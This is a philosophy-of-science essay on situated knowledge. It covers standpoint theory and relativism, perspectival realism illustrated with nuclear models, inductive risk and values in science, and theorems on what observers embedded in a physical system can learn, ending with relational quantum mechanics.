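Sexual selection research widely neglected female traits and behavior. In *The history of sexual selection research*, Ah-King (2022) examines a standard 1994 review of the field and finds 167 studies of how male traits evolve through female choice, but only 30 of how female traits evolve through male choice. When DNA tests showed that many female birds mate with males other than their partners, researchers first assumed that the males had forced or harassed them. In 1988 Susan Smith showed that female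 black-capped chickadees seek out higher-ranked males. Ah-King allows that some of the imbalance has innocent causes, since male ornaments are often easier to see and internal organs harder to study.

She also mentions that a man, Randy Thornhill, led the work on how females influence which sperm fertilise their eggs. This fits Harding's view that men can also start from females' lives. But if anyone can take up a standpoint, counting women and men cannot refute the advantage thesis or do much to confirm it.

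### Relativism without equality

If justification depends on a person's social perspective, standpoint theorists need to explain what justifies their claim that some perspectives are better. Harding says that standpoint theorists are not relativists. For example, she holds that the claim that women's wombs wander about their bodies when they do mathematics is not as true as its denial.

Ashton replies that standpoint theory is a form of relativism, but a harmless one. She counts a view as relativist if it makes three claims:

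1. A belief is justified only relative to some system or practice of inquiry.
2. There is, or could be, more than one such system.
3. There is no neutral way to rank them, because any ranking relies on some system.

Critics usually attack a different claim, that all systems are equally good. Ashton points out that this claim contradicts the first one, because it ranks all systems as equal from a position outside them. Standpoint theorists can reject the equality claim and still accept that their own ranking depends on a perspective. Since everyone always has some perspective, everyone can still say that some beliefs are better than others.

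This answers the charge that anything goes, but astrologers can also rank systems from their own perspective, and will presumably put astrology first. Ashton says that the wish for something stronger is an absolutist intuition, which people who think all knowledge is situated have to give up. She describes a partial remedy from the philosopher Michela Massimi. Each perspective has its own standards, but people with other perspectives can judge whether it meets them. If astrologers promise accurate predictions, astronomers can check the predictions. The test would not rule out a perspective whose followers promised very little.

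Standpoint theorists may not need to accept relativism. In a footnote, Ashton reports Aidan McGlynn's objection that cases where feminist researchers advanced a science seem to show progress in an absolute sense. Ashton thinks a relativist can describe the same progress. But the birdsong case seems simpler, because the ornithologists who ignored female song shared standards of evidence with those who studied it. Both groups accepted recordings, and by those standards the first group had missed something.

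The advantage in this case was in thinking of a question. Harding objects to treating that step as a preliminary, because scientists can test only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so prejudices that affect the choice of hypotheses go unexamined. She is right, and this does limit what a community knows at a given time. But newcomers can remove this limit, so it is weak support for the limit claim.

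### Scanners and maps

The American philosopher Ronald Giere reached a similar position in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) by thinking about instruments instead of social groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* sets out the argument. Every instrument, like the eye, responds to a limited range of inputs. A CAT scan uses X-rays and shows the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays and shows which parts are active. Giere thought theories are selective in the same way. Scientists, like map-makers, build models that resemble the world in the respects that matter to them, and he held that they should claim only this similarity, or at most truth within a perspective.

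Anjan Chakravartty answers that selective instruments don't threaten ordinary realism. A brain has both a structure and a pattern of activity, and two scans can show two of its features without either result being true only "from a perspective". Likewise, salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already saturated with salt. Chemists describe this as a disposition that salt always has and that shows itself in the right conditions, not as a matter of perspective. To challenge realism, Giere needs two successful models that contradict each other.

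### Two pictures of the nucleus

Nuclear physics seems to supply them. In the *liquid-drop model*, the protons and neutrons of an atomic nucleus stick together like molecules in a drop of water. The drop has more energy when its surface is larger or when more protons, which repel one another, are crowded together. For a nucleus with *A* particles, *Z* of them protons, a common version of the formula gives a surface energy of 17.8 × (∛*A*)² MeV (million electronvolts) and a repulsion energy of 0.711 × *Z*² / ∛*A* MeV.

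Suppose that a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two equal halves.

| Energy in MeV | One nucleus (*A* = 236, *Z* = 92) | Two halves (*A* = 118, *Z* = 46 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 680 | 857 |
| Repulsion | 974 | 613 |
| Total | 1,654 | 1,470 |

The formula's other large terms stay the same, so the split should release about 184 MeV. Physicists measure about 200 MeV in all, so the liquid-drop estimate is close.

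In the *shell model*, each particle moves almost freely in its own orbit, and the orbits form shells like those of electrons in an atom. Lead-208 has 126 neutrons, which exactly fill a shell, and removing one of them takes 7.4 MeV. Lead-209 has a single extra neutron outside the full shell, and removing it takes only 3.9 MeV. The liquid-drop formula predicts a decrease about half as large.

The two models conflict, since the particles jostle their neighbours in one and hardly collide in the other. The philosopher Margaret Morrison counted more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible. She argued that a perspectivist cannot say that the nucleus is a classical drop from one perspective and a quantum object from another, because physicists know that it is a quantum object. The drop model is useful but not true, so she concluded that perspectivism is a "re-branded version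 of instrumentalism", the view that theories are only tools for prediction.

Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) answers this problem by treating models as "inferential blueprints", which help scientists work out what is possible. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the contradiction arises only if each model must match its target feature by feature and state the target's essential properties. On this view, physicists use the drop model to suppose that a nucleus behaves like a charged drop and to ask what would happen if it stretched. They infer that beyond some point repulsion will overcome surface tension and the nucleus will split.

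Massimi is a realist about what she calls *modally robust phenomena*, stable events that would occur under a range of conditions and that scientists can infer from varied data and models. Nuclear fission is a fair example, since physicists can detect it by its heat, its fragments or the neutrons it releases, whatever they think of the liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus.

This explains how physicists can use both models without contradicting themselves. But it may concede too much to Morrison, because physicists can say which parts of each model are right. No two neutrons can occupy the same quantum state, and the low-energy states in a nucleus are full. A neutron therefore has few states to scatter into, and moves almost freely even though it is tightly packed. The drop model is wrong about this motion but roughly right about how energy depends on size and charge. In the 1960s Vilen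 Strutinsky combined the models by adding a correction for shells to the drop's energy. In 2022 physicists calculated properties of lead-208 starting from the forces between its particles. Williams wanted the absolute conception to explain why more limited pictures succeed, and these physicists have done this on a small scale.

### Realist or perspectival

The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admire Massimi's book but think that "insofar as it's realist, PR [perspectival realism] isn't perspectival". Massimi writes that regular connections in nature, which she calls *lawlike dependencies*, "do not change with the scientific model or the scientific perspective". These connections keep her view realist, but they are not perspectival. The reviewers also think that the perspectival parts of her view, such as the standards by which scientists pick out the laws of nature, don't require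 realism, because an anti-realist could accept them.

She answers that her theory is about knowledge, not about what exists. In her view, whether a claim is true depends on how the world is, but how a community can justify it depends on the community's instruments, methods and period. She also draws on painting, where a picture can be perspectival because it shows things from a particular vantage point, or because its lines run towards a vanishing point and open a window on to a scene. She thinks scientific models are perspectival in both ways, so scientists who start from different places can look into the same space.

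This position is consistent, since water can have a temperature of its own even though a thermometer's reading depends on the thermometer. But it is close to what realists such as Sankey already believe, and the reviewers are right that calling it "perspectival" adds little to its claims about the world.

Perspective contributes more in Massimi's account of natural kinds, such as electrons or bees. She describes kinds as open-ended groupings of phenomena that scientific communities have arrived at over time, constrained by their contact with lawlike dependencies. The reviewers complain that this blurs the difference between what there is and what we think there is. The argument about colour suggests a way to keep them apart, since the type of eye determines which lights are grouped together but not how much energy each light contains. Similarly, scientists may choose which resemblances to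 base a category on without creating them.

In a critical notice of the same book, Potochnik challenges it from the other side, asking why perspectives should converge at all. Helen Longino found in a detailed study that behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists define human aggression differently, and each field's definition suits its own aims. Potochnik suggests that scientists may discover cross-cutting patterns rather than a single set of kinds. If so, several classifications could each be correct for its purpose. That supports the perspective claim about categories, though which patterns exist is still a matter of fact.

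### The cost of being wrong

Situated knowers also have purposes. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner gave an argument which implies that these purposes affect what scientists should accept.

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
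4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. So scientists have to make value judgements as part of doing science.

Philosophers call the chance of error in such decisions *inductive risk*. Rudner argued that we would demand stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

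We can make this exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *r*, which means *p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If selling a bad batch of buckles is four times as bad as scrapping a good one, the manufacturer should accept that the batch is good once the probability that it is good passes 0.8. If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the threshold is 0.999. So at a probability of 0.95, the manufacturer should sell the buckles but not the drug.

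Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might go to a doctor treating a child or to a vet treating a monkey. A mistake would have different consequences in each case, so no single verdict on the batch would suit both, but both can use the probability.

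Rudner had foreseen this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey could fairly answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a claim about it.

A better response came from the philosopher Heather Douglas in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which looks at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Suppose that 50 slides include 10 clear tumours and 5 borderline ones. The tumour rate is 30 per cent with the borderline cases and 20 per cent without them. Counting them could lead to unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out could mean missing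 a danger to the public. Pathologists have to make this choice before anyone can calculate a probability from the data.

Defenders of value-free science can say that the pathologists should report the 5 borderline slides as borderline. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can usually hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. This works for the slides but becomes impractical when a study contains hundreds of such choices. A regulator who received the results for every combination would have to ask an expert which ones to use. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who advise governments often have to translate their probabilities into a few fixed categories, such as "likely", and that rounding up and rounding down carry different risks.

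Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. The influence of values also shrinks as evidence comes in. Suppose the odds that a batch is good start out even, and each successful test triples them. After two tests the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, which is enough for the buckles. The drug needs seven tests, which bring the odds to 2,187 to 1, a probability above 0.999. People who care about very different things will disagree after three tests but accept the same result after seven.

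## What an observer inside a physical system cannot learn

An observer may face questions that no number of tests would answer, because it is itself a physical system in the world it is testing. This limit is called an *epistemic horizon*. It differs from disagreement about how much evidence a drug needs, which more tests can usually settle. Interaction alone does not create a horizon, as the thermometer in warm water showed, so proving that one exists requires a further premise. Since the 1990s, physicists and philosophers have proved theorems from several such premises.

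### Observers that belong to what they observe

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system evolves deterministically or partly by chance.

A small example shows why the physics matters so little. A sealed box contains a coin and a display, and only the display records anything. The coin lies heads or tails up and the display shows H or T, so the box has four possible states, but the display has only two readings, too few to tell them apart. A bigger display does not help, because one with ten readings gives the box twenty states.

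1. Whatever an observer has recorded at a given moment is a feature of the observer's own physical state.
2. The whole system has at least two states that differ elsewhere but in which the observer's own state is the same.
3. The observer's record is therefore the same in both.
4. So the observer cannot tell them apart.

Someone outside the box can look at both the coin and the display and write down in a notebook which of the four states the box is in. The same reasoning then applies to the larger system that contains the box, the person and the notebook.

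The second step can fail. If the display must match the coin, the box has only two possible states, and the reading shows which one it is in. So an observer who already knows enough about which states are possible can know the state of the whole system, including itself. But a reading of H does not show whether the display is working or stuck.

Breuer also concluded that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. Suppose an apparatus measures whether a particle is "up" or "down". If the ordinary quantum equations hold throughout, the particle and the apparatus end up in a *superposition*, a single joint state that combines "up, and the apparatus reads up" with "down, and the apparatus reads down". In a lottery, by contrast, only one of these is the case, each with probability one half. Both cases give half ups and half downs, and the apparatus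 always matches the particle. Telling them apart requires measuring a different property, at right angles to up and down, on both the particle and the apparatus. The two results always agree for the superposition, but only half the time for the lottery.

The apparatus cannot do this to itself. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, showed that it cannot find out whether it is in the superposition or the lottery, and that it may systematically mistake the superposition for the lottery. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, used Breuer's approach to describe the random results that an observer sees in single events. That is a lot to draw from a theorem about what an observer misses, because an observer who cannot detect a superposition will not necessarily see one definite result.

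### A lamp that defeats its predictor

The box example depends on the display being too small. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found limits that would remain however much an observer could store or compute. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. An *inference device* consists of two functions on this set. One gives the device's *set-up* in each history, which includes the yes-or-no question it is asked. The other gives its answer, which must be "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

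A device *infers* a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, some set-up of the device ensures that it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that set-up. The definition does not refer to time, so it covers observing, predicting and remembering.

No device can infer its own answer.

1. Suppose that a device could.
2. Then some set-up would guarantee a correct answer to "Is your answer 'no'?"
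3. In every history with that set-up, the device would answer "yes" exactly when it answered "no".
4. No history can be like that, so the device cannot infer its own answer.

An ordinary question can have the same effect. Suppose a computer must display a prediction at eleven o'clock of whether a lamp will be off at noon, and someone has wired the lamp to come on at noon if the screen shows "yes" and to stay off if it shows "no". Whichever answer the computer displays will be wrong.

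Wolpert builds the same kind of question for the universe as a whole. He takes all the states in which the computer's screen shows "yes", uses the laws of physics to work out which later states they lead to, and asks the computer whether the universe will be outside those later states. The computer cannot display the correct answer, even if it has unlimited power, the world is perfectly deterministic, and someone programmed in the correct answer beforehand. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could predict the whole future from complete knowledge of the present, and Wolpert says that in a limited sense Laplace was wrong.

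In a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and stresses that the devices need no ability to refer to themselves. The lamp example shows this, because its question mentions only a lamp. The computer fails because its answer affects the outcome in a way that always makes the answer wrong.

Unlike this case, most feedback still allows a correct prediction. Suppose a radio station forecasts that *f* per cent of drivers will take the motorway, and the forecast puts some of them off, so that 90 − *f*/2 per cent take it. If the station forecasts 60 per cent, 60 per cent take it. Wolpert himself points out that engineers routinely build systems that allow for the effects of their own predictions.

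He also shows that, for any quantity, someone could define a device that infers it, though he does not show that anyone could build it. A second computer whose screen has no connection to the lamp could still predict the lamp's state.

### Two predictors

Wolpert proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every set-up of one is compatible with every set-up of the other. Suppose that Carla and Dan are distinguishable devices and that each could infer the other's answer. Carla would have a set-up for the question "Will Dan say yes?" that guarantees that she gives the same answer as Dan. Dan would have a set-up for "Will Carla say no?" that guarantees that he gives the opposite answer to Carla. Because they are distinguishable, they could use these set-ups at the same time, and Carla's answer would then have to be both the same as Dan's and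 the opposite of it.

The condition matters because two devices can infer each other if a single switch controls the set-up of both. In one position their answers always match, and in the other they always differ. So whichever question someone asks either device about the other, one position guarantees a correct answer. But no one can choose the two devices' questions independently.

Now suppose that three people predict each other in a circle. Carla predicts Dan, Dan predicts Ella and Ella predicts Carla, and each asks either "Will they say yes?" or "Will they say no?" All three can be right if an even number of them ask the "no" question. If one or three of them ask it, assuming that all three are right leads to a contradiction. So any two of them can choose their questions freely, as Wolpert also shows, but the third must then ask whichever question keeps the number of "no" questions even.

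He describes a device as having "free will" if the set-up of other devices never restricts its own. At most one device with free will can predict all the others with guaranteed accuracy, which he jokingly calls part of a "monotheism theorem". Two card players who each want to guess the other's next move are in much the same position as Carla and Dan, so each may be a good guesser, but they cannot both be infallible.

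### Disturbance and self-description

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts 2018) similarly proves that observers have some definite yes-or-no properties that they cannot observe perfectly in themselves. The proof assumes that the result of any observation is a property of the observer afterwards, and that an observer who can test for a property can also test for its opposite by swapping "yes" and "no". It then uses a diagonal argument, the kind Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others.

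Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, also uses a diagonal argument, but adds the premise that measuring something always changes the result. Suppose each row of a table lists the results when an observer applies one measurement to each of the observer's measurements, including itself. Replacing every result on the diagonal, where a measurement meets itself, with the changed one gives a new list that differs from every row. The new list therefore describes a measurement that the observer cannot make. The argument depends mostly on the premise that measuring changes the result. Svozil accepts that in classical physics a very light instrument could disturb a heavy object as little as one liked, but he relies on quantum mechanics, in which any exchange involves at least one whole quantum of action, to rule this out.

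He also shows that a system can contain a complete theory of itself. A theorem in the theory of computation guarantees that in any sufficiently powerful programming language, one can write a program that prints its own full text. Similarly, a deterministic system that can carry out any computation can contain a complete description of itself. The system still cannot use this description to predict everything it will do, since no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Containing such a description is compatible with Breuer's theorem, because a program's text stays the same while it runs, whereas the present state of the machine includes how much of the text it has printed.

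### A pointer with unknown momentum

A classical world can have epistemic horizons too. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study a deterministic world of particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer in this world is also a collection of particles. To learn about an object, it uses some of its particles as a pointer and lets them interact with the object. What it learns depends on its *record*, the part of its physical state that carries information, and on how much it knows in advance about the pointer's starting state.

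In a simple case, positions and momenta take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 2. The pointer starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum *k*. During the interaction, the pointer's position increases by the object's position, and the object's momentum decreases by *k*. Nothing else changes. In classical mechanics, the pointer cannot register the object's position in this way without this change in the object's momentum.

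Suppose the object has position 2 and momentum 1.

| Pointer's momentum (*k*) | Pointer's final position | Object's final position | Object's final momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the observer records only the pointer's position, the record is 2 in every row. The observer learns that the object's position was 2 and still is, but learns nothing about the object's momentum, which could now have any value.

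The observer could set up a second pointer to register momentum instead. It would read 1 − *k*, and since *k* is unknown, that reading is compatible with any starting momentum. The pointer would also shift the object's position by an amount equal to the pointer's own unknown momentum, so the observer would no longer know where the object is. The result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although every particle in this world has a definite position and momentum at all times.

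If the observer knows in advance that both pointers have momentum 0, the horizon disappears. The first pointer reads 2, the second reads 1, and the object does not change. Gonda and colleagues prove this in general, using a fully known pointer with twice as many particles as the object.

### Prior information and self-knowledge

They work through every combination of record and starting state. An observer with an empty record learns nothing, and the table shows the other cases. "Half" means the observer can learn the position, the momentum or a combination such as their sum, but not both the position and the momentum.

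| Known in advance about the pointer | Record | Object's past | Object's future | By repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half of own state | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | All of own state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half of own state | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | All of own state | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Half of own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |
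| Everything | All of own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |

An observer who knows nothing about the pointer's initial state can still learn what the object's position and momentum were, by using an interaction that swaps the two states. If the object had position 2 and momentum 1, the pointer ends up with those values, and a full record of the pointer includes both. But the object now has the pointer's original position and momentum, which the observer doesn't know.

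In this world, an observer can generally learn the past more easily than the future. To know how an object was before an interaction, the observer only needs its own record to contain that information. To know how the object is after the interaction, it needs the record and the object to match, and an interaction cannot produce a match from a completely unknown starting state.

The row in which half is known in advance and the record covers the observer's whole state contains what Gonda and colleagues call arguably their most important result. Even with complete self-knowledge, the observer can learn only half by a repeatable measurement, one that would give the same result if someone immediately made it again. The two pointers show that this is not a limit on knowing how the object was and how it is now.

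Let the first pointer have momentum 1 and the second momentum 2, neither known in advance. The first pointer reads 2, and the object's momentum drops from 1 to 0. The second pointer reads 0, and the object's position moves from 2 to 1, because 2 + 2 = 1 in this arithmetic. If the record includes each pointer's momentum, the observer can now work out the object's exact state before and after. The object had position 2 and momentum 0 + 1 = 1, and it now has position 2 + 2 = 1 and momentum 0. But the measurements have changed the object, and anyone who repeats the procedure will find different values.

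The observer in this case can find out everything, but only by changing the object. It still knows the object as it was beforehand, because it keeps track of its own actions. This is a counterexample to Dewey's argument that if looking at a thing changes it, we cannot know it as it was before we looked.

Without a full record, the observer needs fully known pointers to escape the horizon, and it is not obvious where these would come from. In this theory, no physical process can turn a starting state into a more informative one, so if the world began without fully known pointers, nobody could ever make any. Gonda and colleagues suggest that thermodynamics might explain which starting states are available, for instance if the universe began in an unusually ordered condition, but they leave the question open. This is a physical version of Otto's problem with his notebook, since an observer who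 wants to confirm that an instrument is reliable needs something else that it can already rely on.

The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier built a toy theory by assuming that an observer can know at most half of what there is to know, and it reproduces a surprising number of quantum effects. Gonda and colleagues derive his rule for some observers, but only by assuming pointers that are themselves only half known. The match is also with only a restricted part of quantum theory.

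### Proofs from outside

All these proofs describe the world from a position that no observer in it occupies. The first table in the pointer example lists the object's momentum in every row, including the values the observer cannot tell apart. A critic could say that theorists who prove limits on embedded knowers implicitly exempt themselves from those limits.

Proving these theorems does not require a view from outside the world. Someone who proves a theorem about the box with the coin needs to know which four states are possible, but not which one a particular box is in. Embedded knowers can learn general truths of this kind, and Svozil's result suggests that they could even write down a complete theory of their own world. The theorems also show only what observers could learn if the world worked in a certain way, and people inside the world can reason about that.

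Gonda and colleagues assume that their observers know the laws, the details of the interaction and the range of possible starting states, although none of this has to be in the observers' records. If the observers had to store it all physically, they would presumably do worse.

The limit claim combines two ideas, that nobody can have complete knowledge and that nobody can have standpoint-free knowledge, but the theorems support only the first. If Breuer's reasoning applies to the universe as a whole, no observer can know its complete present state, because every observer is inside it. But "the object had position 2" is true for every observer, whether or not a particular observer can find it out, just as the invariant interval between two events is the same for every observer. Bernard Williams could accept all these theorems, since he wanted a description that depends as little as possible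 on who gives it, not an inventory of every particle.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have met the same problem in designing agents. In "Embedded Agency" (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast real agents with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, giving more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It affects its environment but isn't part of it, like someone playing a video game through a controller. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the computable environments it considers could contain it. A real agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold an exact model of everything, and it may have to reason about copies of itself or about changes to its own workings. Demski and Garrabrant argue that we lack a good theory of rational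 action for such agents, and that part of the difficulty is that they have to decide what to do before they know enough.

### Facts relative to an observer

In the world of the pointers, the object always has a definite momentum, even when some observer cannot know it. Some interpreters of quantum physics hold that there is often no such fact. Their main example comes from the physicist Eugene Wigner. Alice measures a particle in a closed laboratory and sees a definite result. Bob, outside, applies the quantum equations to the whole laboratory and gets a superposition of every result she might have seen.

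Adlam (2024) explains in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* that if the quantum equations hold without exception, Bob isn't merely ignorant of what Alice saw. He could later make a joint measurement on Alice and the particle that distinguishes a superposition from a random choice of one definite outcome. The two results would always agree, whereas they would agree only half the time if one outcome had been the case all along. On the view she calls *physical perspectivalism*, the particle has one state relative to Alice and another relative to Bob.

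Carlo Rovelli's *relational quantum mechanics* (1996) is the best-known version. On this view, a quantum description always gives the state of one system relative to another, and any physical system, even a thermometer, can be the observer. Perspectives in this sense have nothing to do with consciousness or opinions.

Adlam distinguishes two forms of the view. *Strong* perspectivalists hold that every physical fact is relative to some perspective. *Moderate* perspectivalists hold that only facts about the kind of thing an observer could directly experience are relative, and they allow more abstract facts that are the same for everyone. Special relativity resembles the moderate view, since the pilot and the people on Earth measure different times but agree about the spacetime interval.

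Adlam gives two main arguments for the moderate form. First, Wigner's example is puzzling only if both Alice's and Bob's results obey quantum mechanics, and that is already a fact about how their perspectives are related, which belongs to neither perspective. Second, some defenders of the strong view avoid influences that act instantly across a distance by supposing that Alice and Bob never share a perspective. If so, Alice can never learn what Bob found, and scientists can never really compare their results. A strong perspectivalist could reply that whenever Alice asks Bob, she gets an answer that makes sense from her perspective. This avoids a contradiction, but she learns nothing from the answer about what he saw from his. Adlam seems right that the ability to compare results is too much to give up.

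Gonda and colleagues classify their own model as moderate in Adlam's sense, because it keeps a description of the world that belongs to no observer. The label fits imperfectly. Adlam insists that physical perspectivalism is not about knowledge, but the observers in their model differ only in what they know about an object whose state is the same for all of them.

General relativity gives perspectivalists a further reason for their view. Many physicists think that, because of the theory's basic symmetry, the statement that a pendulum is at a certain position at a certain time has no physical meaning by itself. On their view, physical meaning belongs to relations, such as the pendulum's position when a particular clock shows noon. An observer can use any clock as a reference, and the relation between that clock and the pendulum is then a fact for everyone.

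Daniel Harlow, Mykhaylo Usatyuk and Ying Zhao made a more radical proposal in 2025 about closed universes, which are finite but have no edge. Some calculations in quantum gravity suggest that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state. From outside, there would then be no different states to distinguish, which is hard to reconcile with the variety that anyone living in such a universe would see. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao propose that an observer inside can describe its experiences with ordinary quantum mechanics, using a number of independent states that grows exponentially with the observer's size. The description is approximate, but the errors are extremely small for a large observer.

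If this is correct, the perspective claim would hold in a way that Kant and Putnam never considered, because how rich the physical description is would depend on having an observer inside to give it. But the proposal belongs to an unfinished theory of quantum gravity. Its rule for how much each observer can describe is also stated without adopting any one observer's perspective.
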